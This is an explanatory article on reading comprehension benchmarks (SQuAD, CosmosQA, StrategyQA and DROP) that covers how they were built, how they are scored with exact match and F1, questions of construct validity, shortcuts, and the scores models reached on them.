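# Multi-hop reading comprehension benchmarks, external knowledge and what their scores show

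## Reading tests whose answers are copied from the passage

A reading comprehension benchmark is a fixed collection of texts, questions and reference answers. Researchers give a language model (a program trained to predict words in a very large body of text) each question with its text, compare the model's answer with the reference answer, and average the results. The text given with the question is called the context, and one piece of it is a passage. In the simplest benchmarks, the context is a single paragraph and the answer is a phrase from it. Later benchmarks also require everyday knowledge, arithmetic, facts from several documents, or a web search.

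The average is easy to compute, but it is much harder to say what it is evidence of, even for the simplest kind of test.

### SQuAD

In 1999, researchers tested programs on school reading exercises with 600 questions. By 2015, they could choose between good datasets that were too small to train modern models and huge ones that software had generated, for instance by deleting a name from the summary of a news story and asking for the missing name. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried to combine size and quality in *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset.

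SQuAD was built from 536 articles, sampled from the 10,000 top-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and cut into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, earned $9 an hour to write the questions. A worker spent about four minutes on each paragraph, typed up to five questions about it, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The interface reminded workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting, because repeating the paragraph's wording in a question makes the answer easier to find. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For the portions set aside for testing, other workers answered the same questions, so that each had at least three human answers.

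In these tests, every answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. The main reason for this rule is that a program can score a span by comparing two strings, while an answer in free prose needs a judge. The task still isn't trivial, because the model gets no list of options and a 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 possible spans. But the rule excludes any question whose answer the paragraph implies but doesn't contain word for word.

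One published SQuAD question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", on a paragraph in which precipitation "falls under gravity". The reader has to find that phrase and recognize that "under" names a cause. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 questions by hand into overlapping categories. Of these, 64.1% differed from the answer sentence in grammatical structure, 33.3% used a synonym for a word in it, and only 13.6% required combining sentences. The typical SQuAD question is therefore a reworded version of one sentence with a piece missing. The strongest program in the original paper, a simple statistical classifier, picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Its errors were mostly in finding the exact span within the sentence.

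### Exact match and F1

SQuAD came with two scoring rules that most of the later benchmarks took over or adapted. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the answer is then identical to a reference answer and 0 if it isn't. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Mohammadi, Ramezani and Baraani (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-hop Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets and Metrics*, set out the calculation, which treats each answer as a bag of words in no particular order:

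- precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "the Harbor Museum" and the model answers "Harbor Museum in York". Dropping the article leaves two words in the reference and four in the model's answer, and they share two. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the model gets its highest F1 against any of them. The benchmark score is the mean over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

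Neither exact match nor F1 accounts for meaning. If the reference answer is "Harbor Museum", the wrong answer "Harbor Hotel" gets an F1 of 0.5, while the correct answer "The answer is the Harbor Museum" gets an F1 of only 0.67 and an exact match of 0.

### The human score

*SQuAD* reported a human score of 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated it by scoring the second worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

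Within months of SQuAD's release, models were approaching human scores. *NewsQA* (2016), the paper on a rival dataset of news articles, reported 77.8 F1 for the best published SQuAD model. It also gave two human scores, 90.5 from SQuAD's makers and 80.7 from the *NewsQA* team, which used a different method. The model trailed people by about 13 points on the first and 3 on the second.

Teams submitted their models to Stanford, which ran them on hidden test questions and published the results on a leaderboard. In January 2018, two entries passed the human exact-match score of 82.304 on the revised version 1.1. Microsoft's entry of 3 January scored 82.650 and Alibaba's of 5 January scored 82.440. The press ran headlines like Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). But the two entries' F1 scores, 88.5 and 88.6, were still below the human score of 91.2, which no model passed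 until 26 September.

An exact match always has an F1 of 1, so we can calculate the average F1 of the other answers from the leaderboard figures. It was about a half for people and about a third for Microsoft's model. When people missed the reference string, their answers tended to overlap with it, while the model's more often came from elsewhere in the paragraph. The model probably led on exact match because it had trained on tens of thousands of highlighted answers and had learned where workers usually start and stop a highlight, which isn't what most people mean by reading.

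Full Fact, in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), rejected the comparison for a different reason. The workers whose answers produced the human score were paid about six cents a question, with a suggested pace of 24 seconds each. One vague question about the home of the Scottish Parliament lowered the human score because one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others named the Parliament building. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg told the fact-checkers that the human evaluation was meant to assess the quality of the dataset, not to measure what people can do.

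### Questions with no answer

Every question in the original SQuAD also had an answer in its paragraph, which readers outside a test can't count on. A model could therefore pick the span that looked most related to the question without checking that the paragraph supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) removed that guarantee by introducing SQuAD 2.0, for which crowd workers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer of the right type in the text. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The act is the tempting wrong answer to the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"

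On an unanswerable question, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other response. Unanswerable questions make up 4,332 of the 8,862 in the test set, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9. The best model in the paper scored 66.3 F1, closer to that program's score than to the human score of 89.5. The same model design had scored 85.8 on the older version of the test.

Much of the test's difficulty came from its tempting wrong answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues also generated unanswerable questions automatically, either by pairing a question with a different paragraph from the same article or by swapping names, numbers and antonyms in the question. The best model scored 83.0 and 89.6 F1 on development sets built in these two ways, but 67.6 on the set whose unanswerable questions were written by people. When models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half the time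 they gave exactly the span that the question's writer had intended as a tempting wrong answer.

SQuAD 2.0 also had a better human score, based on a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. The score had been on the leaderboard for less than ten months when an entry passed it on both exact match and F1 on 20 March 2019.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

That entry used BERT, and research on reading benchmarks up to about 2020 is full of results from BERT and related models. Today's models take these tests differently, which affects what a score can show.

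Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a model to predict hidden words in 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on a benchmark's own practice questions (87,599 for SQuAD 1.1) and adjusted all its weights for that one task. For SQuAD, the model learns to compute, for each word of the passage, the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. Its output is a start and an end position, so it can select the wrong words but cannot produce an answer that isn't copied from the passage. Each benchmark needs a separately fine-tuned copy of the model. BERT reached 93.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1.

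A prompted model gets no such practice. Its weights stay fixed, and the user describes the task in the input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the variants of prompting their standard names. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt typically adds 10 to 100. The paper's model, GPT-3, scored 59.5, 65.4 and 69.8 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 in these three settings, when the best fine-tuned model scored 93.0. People nearly always use present models by prompting, but these early scores are no guide to how well those models perform.

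High scores can mislead for different reasons in fine-tuned and prompted models. A fine-tuned model has trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same workers under the same instructions, so it can learn their habits along with the task. Brown and colleagues warned that such scores may exaggerate real ability even when they are nominally at human level. A prompted model has much less chance to pick up a dataset's quirks, but its training data may have included the material. When Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for overlaps, they flagged more than 90% of SQuAD 2.0. In every case they inspected by hand, the data contained the source passage but not the question with its answer, so GPT-3 had probably trained on many of the passages.

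Prompted models also write their answers freely, so a full sentence can lose points for its form, as the museum example showed.

### The benchmarks that followed

When SQuAD left little room for improvement, researchers built tests of skills it rarely required. HotpotQA (2018) contains questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. These are called multi-hop questions, where a hop is the step of finding a fact that the next step or the answer depends on. DROP (2019) requires counting, sorting and arithmetic with information in a paragraph. CosmosQA (2019) requires everyday knowledge that a short narrative leaves unstated. MuSiQue (2021) returned to combining facts, with questions designed to make skipping a hop harder. Newer tests place the evidence in long documents or on the open web.

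Each of these additions is a claim about what a right answer takes, and somebody has to check it.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists have the same problem with examinations. They call what a test is meant to measure a construct, and a test that measures it has construct validity. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021) applied this idea to reading benchmarks in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*. They started from a psychological account in which a reader works at three levels: the words and grammar of each sentence, the local links between statements, and a situation model, which is a coherent picture of what is going on, built from the text and background knowledge.

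Their example is a short story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and wanders into a forest. A reader can answer "Who climbed out of the castle?" from one sentence, but needs a mental picture of the situation to answer "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" A program could answer a third question, "Where did the princess wander after escaping?", by looking for a word that names a place, even though the question seems to require linking "she" to the princess and the climb to an escape.

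Sugawara and colleagues adopt a scheme that divides construct validity into six aspects, including whether the questions cover the range of skills and whether scores carry over to other tests. They consider the substantive aspect the most important, which is whether the questions assess the intended steps of comprehension. They conclude that this has not been verified for most existing datasets.

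For a reading benchmark, the inference from a high score to an ability needs five premises:

1. A model cannot answer the question without the text.
2. It cannot answer without every step that the question's makers intended.
3. The facts it needs come from the intended source.
4. The scoring rule credits right answers and only those.
5. The result survives changes to the input that leave the answer unchanged.

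The first three divide up the substantive aspect. The fourth is about the reliability of the marking, and the fifth about robustness.

Several of these premises are doubtful for SQuAD. Sugawara and colleagues cite work in which models kept their predictions after researchers deleted part of the question, which is hard to reconcile with the second premise. They also cite work in which an added distracting sentence easily led successful systems to wrong answers, which contradicts the fifth. The fourth fails in small ways whenever F1 gives partial credit for the name of a wrong museum. The third is doubtful because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, as did much of BERT's training text.

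One remedy is to filter out questions that a model can answer by a shortcut, a way to the right answer that skips steps the question was meant to require. Sugawara and colleagues argue that such a filter cannot separate biases from knowledge. A pattern that holds only inside one dataset is a bias, while one that holds across everyday experience is common sense, and whether a model may rely on it depends on what the test is for. SQuAD's answers were supposed to come from the paragraph, yet in the hand-sorted sample 9.1% of the questions needed some world knowledge to connect them with the right sentence.

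## Questions that need knowledge the passage does not state

Few SQuAD questions need world knowledge, but nearly every CosmosQA question is supposed to. External knowledge is anything the answer needs that the passage doesn't state. It comes in three kinds, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

Everyday knowledge covers the causes, motives and consequences that almost any adult could supply, so writers rarely state them. For instance, a bleeding man needs medical help, and parents don't leave babies alone at home. Recallable facts are more specific, such as which Greek god ruled the underworld. A person may remember them from school, and a model may have stored them during training, in which case researchers call them parametric knowledge. Readers have to look up other facts, which are too obscure or too recent for anyone to be expected to remember. Which facts need looking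 up depends on the reader. A model trained on all of Wikipedia can recall a lot that most people would have to search for.

Each CosmosQA question comes with one short passage and tests everyday knowledge that the passage does not state. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) lists CosmosQA in the same category as HotpotQA, but CosmosQA does not require combining information from multiple documents.

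### Building CosmosQA

Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *COSMOS QA*, took their passages from personal blogs, where people describe events without explaining what any reader would understand. Each passage has between 30 and 150 words. Crowd workers wrote up to two questions about a passage, with the instruction that the questions should need common sense. Huang and colleagues suggested four categories:

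- causes of events (why might this have happened?)
- effects of events (what might happen before, during or after this?)
- facts about people and things (what is probably true of this person?)
- counterfactuals (what might happen if an event had gone differently?)

More than 83% of the right answers don't appear in the passage, so a model chooses among four options instead of copying a span. The workers also wrote these options, and their instructions recommended using few of the passage's words in right answers and many in wrong ones. That advice seems to have worked, since a program that compares each option's words with stretches of the passage scored 24.9%, about what guessing would get.

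Three other workers then checked each question. Huang and colleagues kept 33,219 questions for which at least two checkers picked the intended answer and all three found the material acceptable. For another 2,369, at least one checker thought the question needed no common sense or could be answered without the passage. The researchers replaced the right answer to these questions with "None of the above", which became the new right answer. So that this option would not always be correct, they also substituted it for a wrong answer in 70% of the other questions. The two groups total 35,588 questions.

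### The writer who needs help dressing

In one passage, a blogger finds it humbling to need someone to dress them every morning, tie their shoes and put up their hair. Small chores take more effort than ever. The blogger adds that they aren't dying, then moves on to a visit from friends. The question is why the writer might have needed someone to dress him. The options are that he dislikes putting effort into these tasks, that he has a physical disability, that he is bad at doing his own hair, and "None of the above".

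The official answer is that the writer has a disability, which the passage never mentions. A reader has to assume that adults dress themselves unless something prevents them, and that the obstacle is usually physical. Details in the passage then count against the other options. Someone who just disliked the effort wouldn't find the help humbling, and a lack of skill with hair doesn't explain the shoes. The official answer is the best of the four, but the passage doesn't prove it. A broken wrist would fit just as well, and perhaps better, since the difficulty seems to be new.

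Huang and colleagues classified 500 questions by hand, excluding those whose answer was "None of the above", and judged that 93.8% needed common sense. The largest groups were about the causes and effects of an event (27.2%), facts about a situation (23.8%) and motives (16.0%). Only 4.4% were counterfactuals.

The best model in the paper, a fine-tuned BERT with extra layers for comparing the passage, question and options, scored 68.4%. People scored 94.0%, based on a majority vote of three workers on each of 200 questions. Having options to choose from made the task much easier. When a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating model, had to write its own answers, three judges unanimously accepted only 29% of them.

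### Answering without the passage

The disability is the obvious answer to the dressing question even if you read only the question and the options. The checkers had been told to look out for such questions, but this one stayed in the dataset. If CosmosQA has many like it, it does not meet the first of the five premises from the previous section, that a model cannot answer without the text.

A partial-input test withholds part of the input to see how much of the score remains. Huang and colleagues ran one on fine-tuned BERT. In the table, the third column shows the score minus the 25% that a model would get by guessing, and the fourth shows that difference as a share of what BERT achieves with the full input.

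| What BERT receives | Accuracy | Points above chance | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% | 42.1 | 100% |
| Passage and options | 64.5% | 39.5 | 94% |
| Question and options | 55.9% | 30.9 | 73% |
| Options only | 40.3% | 15.3 | 36% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the parts of the input carry overlapping information. Every row includes the options, so any clues in them count each time. The passage and the question can also substitute for each other. Removing the question lowers the above-chance score by 6% and removing the passage lowers it by 27%, but removing both lowers it by 64%, almost twice the sum. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to the small variety of question types. For example, a model given a story and four possible motives can predict that the question is about a motive.

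BERT scored 56% on CosmosQA without the passage and 11 points higher with it, so a score of 56% is no evidence that a model has used the passage.

It is less clear what the remaining points measure. A model given just the four options can only exploit differences in how workers wrote right and wrong answers, or in how sensible the answers sound. "None of the above" appears in most questions but is right in only 8.4% of the test questions, so a program that never chose it and otherwise guessed would score about 28%. The best model did tend to avoid it. A sample of 100 of its errors suggests that it missed about half of the questions for which "None of the above" was right, and about 30% of the rest. But 28% is well below 40.3%, so there must be other patterns to exploit as well.

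Adding the question to the options brings another 15.6 points. This gain may well be legitimate, because the test is meant to measure common sense, such as knowing that people who need help getting dressed are usually ill or injured. Bias and common sense are hard to tell apart here, as Sugawara and colleagues warned. The partial-input results are therefore stronger evidence against CosmosQA as a test of reading than as a test of everyday knowledge.

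### Supplying the missing knowledge

If models failed CosmosQA because they lacked everyday knowledge, giving them some should help. Two systems from 2020 tried this in different ways, both starting from RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2020) added written evidence to the model's input in *Commonsense Evidence Generation and Injection in Reading Comprehension*. In one example, an old man lies bleeding on the sidewalk while a young man nearby dials his phone, and the question is what may happen after the call. One program generates a sentence of evidence, in this case that the young man will call for medical attention. Another draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts stored as triples, such as one linking "blood" to "hospital" by the relation "at location". RoBERTa then receives the passage, question, option and evidence together.

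The system scored 83.6% on the test questions, against 79.2% for RoBERTa alone. Most of that gain remained without the evidence. Liu and colleagues had also changed how the model compares the options, and when they kept those changes but removed the evidence, accuracy on the development questions fell only from 83.2% to 82.1%, a difference of 33 questions out of about 3,000. The sentence generator had also trained on CosmosQA's own passages, questions and right answers, so its sentences may be closer to draft answers than to outside knowledge.

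Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *K-Adapter*, put the knowledge into the model instead of the input. They attached small networks called adapters to RoBERTa and trained only the adapters. The factual adapter learned to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, using 5.5 million sentences matched to Wikidata, a database of encyclopedic facts. A second adapter learned grammatical relations between words. With both adapters, accuracy on CosmosQA rose from 80.59% to 81.83%. With the factual adapter alone, it rose to 80.93%.

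The same factual adapter helped much more on Quasar-T, where a model answers trivia questions from retrieved paragraphs. It raised exact match from 40.83 to 46.20. We would expect this if everyday knowledge and recallable facts are different things, because a database that records who founded a company contains little that would help a model work out why someone would clean out their cupboards.

General training raised CosmosQA scores far more than either kind of injection. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa added about 12 points. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reported 91.8% for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on six commonsense datasets, including CosmosQA. Within two years of the benchmark's publication, the gap between model and human scores had shrunk from 26 points to about 2. Ordinary text had apparently contained the missing premises, and larger models were better at learning them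 from it.

### Scores of large language models

All of these were fine-tuned models, with more than 25,000 CosmosQA questions to practice on. Scores for prompted models are scarcer. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested open models that had seen only five worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy on CosmosQA |
|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 91.5% |
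| Yi-6B | 86.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8% |
| MPT-7B | 31.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.0% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The answers to CosmosQA's test questions are not public, so Ye and colleagues used questions from the training and development sets, which had been online since 2019 and may have been in the models' training data. They also added "I don't know" and "None of the above" as options to every question, although most CosmosQA questions already had a version of the second.

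Even so, the table shows that CosmosQA separated small models very well in 2024, with scores from chance level to nearly human. The best models had almost no room left to score higher. Qwen-14B, a small model by present standards, was within three points of the human score, and the larger Qwen-72B did better still. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than either, so CosmosQA can hardly rank them.

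Researchers still use CosmosQA's questions for other purposes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses them to score the reasoning that models write, with and without the right answer supplied. To rank models on common sense, researchers have had to write harder questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collects 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive to the lot where you have to return a rental car. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 80.3% and the weakest, GPT-4o, got 39.7%. Newer models have come out since, but the spread suggests that models that reached human scores on CosmosQA had mastered only the everyday knowledge that blog readers need, with four options to choose from.

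### Questions that leave the steps unstated too

A CosmosQA question at least comes with a story, and it is usually clear what kind of premise is missing. StrategyQA offers neither. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, wrote it to test questions whose wording conceals the steps needed to answer them. Compare "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Both take the same steps:

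1. When did Aristotle live?
2. When was the laptop invented?
3. Do the two periods overlap?

The first question spells out this comparison, but the second doesn't mention dates, so the reader has to think of comparing them. Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a question is explicit if you can write out the steps using only its own vocabulary and function words, and implicit if you need new content words.

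StrategyQA has 2,780 yes-or-no questions. Geva and colleagues showed the crowd workers who wrote them only a Wikipedia title, a short description of its subject and the intended answer, so that they wouldn't borrow a text's wording. The team then tested several models on each question and discarded any that too many answered correctly, which removed more than half. For the remaining questions, workers wrote out the reasoning steps and found Wikipedia paragraphs that supported them. Two experts judged that 81% of a sample of 100 questions required several unstated steps.

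The facts are also unstated, and they are of all three kinds. Most people know that a monocle serves one eye, which is enough to decide whether it would suit a cyclops. The question of whether Hades and Osiris would compete for real estate in the underworld requires recallable facts about two mythologies. Nearly everyone would have to look up what a Toyota Prius battery is made of to decide whether a microwave could melt it. Experts who answered 100 of the questions with access to Wikipedia got 87% right with an average of only 1.25 searches per question, so they were evidently recalling part of what they needed.

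Geva and colleagues also tested how much the facts help. Always giving the more common answer scores 53.9%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on related datasets and then on StrategyQA, scored 63.6% from the question alone. Adding ten paragraphs from a search program did not change its score, because the program found only 17% of the paragraphs that workers had marked. When given the marked paragraphs instead, RoBERTa scored 70.7%.

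More than half of the gain over always giving the most common answer was therefore available without any text. This is partly by design, because StrategyQA doesn't promise that a passage contains the answer, and a model can legitimately use what it learned in training about when laptops appeared. It would be a fault in CosmosQA. But the StrategyQA score doesn't show whether a model used such knowledge or guessed well between yes and no.

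Even with the right paragraphs, the model scored 16 points below people, so missing facts were not its only problem. Adding the written steps raised its score to only 72.0%, about six more correct answers on a test of 490 questions. A model of that generation could still fail to carry out a plan when given both the plan and the facts.

StrategyQA is still used. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) includes it in an evaluation of 20 models, classed as commonsense reasoning. That label fits the monocle question better than the battery question. A model can lose points on StrategyQA because it lacks common sense, because it never learned an encyclopedic fact, or because it didn't find the right steps, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these causes. MuSR, a later test, again puts the case facts in a story and leaves the reader to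 supply everyday premises.

### Answers that most people find plausible

CosmosQA asks questions such as why a blogger probably cleaned out the cupboards, and the answers, unlike dates, can't be checked in an encyclopedia. The official answer is the one that the question's author intended and at least two of three checkers chose. One could object that the test therefore measures agreement with crowd workers, and that calling the result "accuracy" overstates it.

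Some CosmosQA questions have a plausible option that is scored as wrong. In one passage, a mother with no family or friends to help finds a daycare center, and the question asks what would happen if she couldn't find one. The answer marked correct is that she would look for a babysitter. BERT chose the option that she would leave the baby alone at home, which Huang and colleagues reasonably count as a failure of common sense. Another option was that she would take the baby to work. Some parents do this, but the scoring counts it as just as wrong as leaving the baby alone.

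In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) measured how common such cases are in two similar benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. For 250 questions, they had five people rate how plausible each option was without seeing the others. In 22.4% of the questions, the highest-rated option wasn't the official answer. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and making up for it. People rated "proud" highest, but the official answer is one of the other two options, "relieved" or "accomplished".

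That figure probably overstates the problem, because people who take a test see all the options together. When Palta and colleagues presented the questions that way, the majority choice matched the official answer in more than 87% of cases. The disputed questions still distort scores. People agreed with the official answer on about 71% of them, compared with more than 92% of the others. Nine language models averaged 54% on the disputed Social IQa questions and 84% on the rest.

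Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, take the objection further by doing without official answers. They asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with various statements and whether they thought most others would. A person or model scores well by sharing the majority's opinion and predicting it correctly. Of 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and some small open models matched or beat GPT-4 and GPT-5. This ranking has little in common with the usual ones, which suggests that agreeing with people is a different skill from picking the official answer. But many of the statements were harder to agree on than anything in CosmosQA, where choosing the most likely of four explanations for a particular event leaves much less room for opinion. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of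 success is showing up".

The objection is even weaker for StrategyQA, whose writers had to avoid questions without a definite answer. Experts who checked 100 of its answers on the web agreed with 94 and disagreed with 2.

Disputes over plausibility mainly affect how to read the top of CosmosQA's scale. The human score of 94.0% is partly a product of selection, since the makers had removed questions on which too few checkers chose the intended answer. All the question writers lived in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, so the standard of plausibility also reflects those countries. Such disputes couldn't account for the gap when the best model was 26 points behind people, but they could account for all of the difference between a model at 92% and another at 95%.

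## Questions that need counting, sorting and arithmetic

A DROP passage usually contains all the facts needed to answer a question, unlike a CosmosQA story, which leaves out a fact that the reader has to supply. But the passage often doesn't state the answer, so the reader has to compute it from several places in the text. DROP stands for Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs, where "discrete" refers to operations with definite steps, such as adding, counting and sorting. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) created *DROP* more to make models analyze a whole paragraph in detail than to test arithmetic for its own sake.

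### Which kicker kicked the most field goals?

One DROP passage summarizes an American football game between Denver and Carolina, and the question asks which kicker kicked the most field goals. A reader can answer it in four steps:

1. Find the kicks. The published excerpt reports field goals of 43, 39, 44 and 42 yards.
2. Group them by kicker. Matt Prater made the first and John Kasay made the other three.
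3. Count each group. Prater has one and Kasay has three.
4. Take the largest. The answer is John Kasay.

The answer appears word for word in the passage, but no single sentence supports it. BiDAF, a 2017 reading model that copies its answers from the passage, chose Matt Prater, the first kicker named in the excerpt.

Dua and colleagues classified 350 questions by the operations they require:

| Operation | Share | Example |
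|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far above its $12 million estimate did a painting sell? |
| Selection | 19.4% | Which of two named people was the professor who helped produce a play? |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Did Charles travel first to Castile or to Barcelona? |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? |
| Addition | 11.7% | What was the date on the day after 2 March 1992? |
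| Sorting | 11.7% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? |
| Several spans | 6.0% | In which three villages were people killed? |
| Working out what a name or pronoun refers to | 3.7% | How long after marrying did a man succeed his father-in-law? |
| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | How many of 60,000 adherents remained after a 75% fall? |
| Other | 6.8% | What does AFR stand for? |

The shares add up to 126% because some questions need more than one operation. On average, a question depends on 2.18 spans, which lie 26 words apart, and a fifth of the questions need at least three spans. Some DROP questions are similar to SQuAD's, though. The question about the play requires no computation, because the passage calls one of the two people a "university professor and playwright" in the same sentence that says he produced it.

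### Writing questions that BiDAF failed

Dua and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages with many numbers, because their trials had shown that complex questions were easiest to write for these. Summaries of professional football games and history articles worked particularly well. The team also sampled from other passages with at least twenty numbers, and collected about 7,000 passages in total.

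Crowd workers saw five passages at a time and earned $5 for writing at least 12 questions about any of them. They had examples of the intended operations to imitate. BiDAF ran in the background and tried to answer each question as they wrote it, and they could submit only questions it answered incorrectly. This method, called writing questions with a model in the loop, produced 96,567 questions, of which 77,409 are for training.

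An answer can be one or more spans from the passage or the question, a date, or a number. To keep scoring simple, workers could give a number as the answer only if the question named the unit, as in "How many yards?" Numbers make up about two thirds of the answers in the training set. For each development and test question, other workers supplied at least two more answers. Workers agreed well on numbers but less well on spans, with Cohen's kappas of 0.81 and 0.62 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect).

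### "Only linguistic facility"

Dua and colleagues write that DROP needs "only linguistic facility", unlike benchmarks that also require a search or outside facts. They concede that it also requires simple numerical reasoning. In a footnote, they admit that some questions need a little knowledge of sports, which they expected models to learn from the many football questions in the training set.

The claim holds for the question about Kasay. Someone who had never heard of a field goal could answer it, because the passage uses the same term for every kick. The claim is less secure for a passage about a game between Houston and Oakland that *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) reprints from DROP. "How many yards was the longest field goal?" again requires only matching the term and comparing 33, 21, 53 and 24. But another question asks who caught the longest touchdown, and the answer is Chaz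 Schilens, who caught a 91-yard pass. The passage also mentions an 80-yard punt return for a touchdown. A player who returns a punt has usually caught it too, but football writers use "caught a touchdown" only for passes. The distinction doesn't affect the answer here, because 91 is more than 80. If the pass had covered 70 yards, a reader who didn't know the usage could easily have named the wrong player.

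Other questions need everyday knowledge. In one passage, a player called Smith is sidelined by a muscle he tore in practice, and the question is how many quarters he played. The answer is 0, which follows only if you know that a sidelined player doesn't play. Dua and colleagues examined 100 errors by their own model and found that 23 involved specialist knowledge or common sense.

The most common unstated premise is probably mathematical. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019) reprints a census passage in which 22.5% of the people are German. The question asks what percentage are not, so the reader has to subtract 22.5 from 100, a number the question doesn't state. Hu and colleagues' model handled 11.5% of the development questions this way and got nearly all of them right.

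So DROP needs a little external knowledge, and the same few rules come up repeatedly. A fine-tuned model can learn these rules from the training questions, as Dua and colleagues expected, and a prompted model has probably already learned them from ordinary text.

### A stricter F1

Ordinary F1 gives credit for shared words, so it is poorly suited to numerical answers. If the reference answer is "12 yards" and a model answers "10 yards", F1 is 0.5 because one of the two words matches, even though the number is wrong. DROP's version sets F1 to 0 whenever the numbers don't match.

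For answers with several spans, the scoring program pairs each span in the model's answer with one in the reference, computes F1 for each pair, and averages the results. A model that names only two of three villages therefore gets about 0.67.

### From 33 to 90

The best existing system, BERT, scored 32.7 F1 on the test questions, while experts scored 96.4. The experts were Dua and colleagues themselves, who answered 560 questions and compared their answers with all the reference answers. This method is more lenient towards people than SQuAD's, which scored one crowd worker against the others.

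Part of the gap between BERT and the experts arose because BERT could only copy spans from the passage, and 45% of the training questions have answers that can't be copied from it. On the development set, BERT scored 70.1 F1 on questions with a single span as the answer, but only 14.8 on those with a number as the answer.

Dua and colleagues' own model, NAQANet, reached 47.0 by adding other ways to answer. It first predicts what type of answer the question needs. For a count, it picks a number from 0 to 9. For addition or subtraction, it marks each number in the passage with a plus, a minus or a zero, and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Suppose a passage gives a town's population as 218,590 and its number of households as 79,667, and the question is how many more people than households the town has. The model should mark the first number plus, the second minus and all the others zero,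 which gives 138,923.

Hu and colleagues' model, MTMSN, raised the score to 79.9 later the same year. It reads the text with BERT and can also subtract a number from 100 or return several spans. Adding the large version of BERT to a model like NAQANet raised the development score from 49.2 to 67.4, and MTMSN's other changes brought it to 80.5. When MTMSN could not subtract from 100, its score fell to 70.9. Much of the progress on DROP therefore came from researchers noticing which kinds of answer the dataset contained and building an output for each. By 2021, a similar specialized model, NumNet+, had reached 84.8 (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2021, *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*).

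Large prompted models reached this range without any special parts. OpenAI's page *simple evals* lists these scores for prompts with three worked examples, along with some that other companies reported for their own models:

| Model | DROP F1 |
|---|---|
| o1 | 90.2 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 89.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.2 |
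| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.0 |
| o3, default effort | 80.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 |

GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-4.1 models, scores higher than GPT-4.1 on DROP, even though it trails GPT-4.1 by 20 points on a test of competition mathematics. At this level, DROP scores probably depend heavily on how a model words its answers and handles unclear questions, since the smaller model is unlikely to be better at subtracting one number in a paragraph from another.

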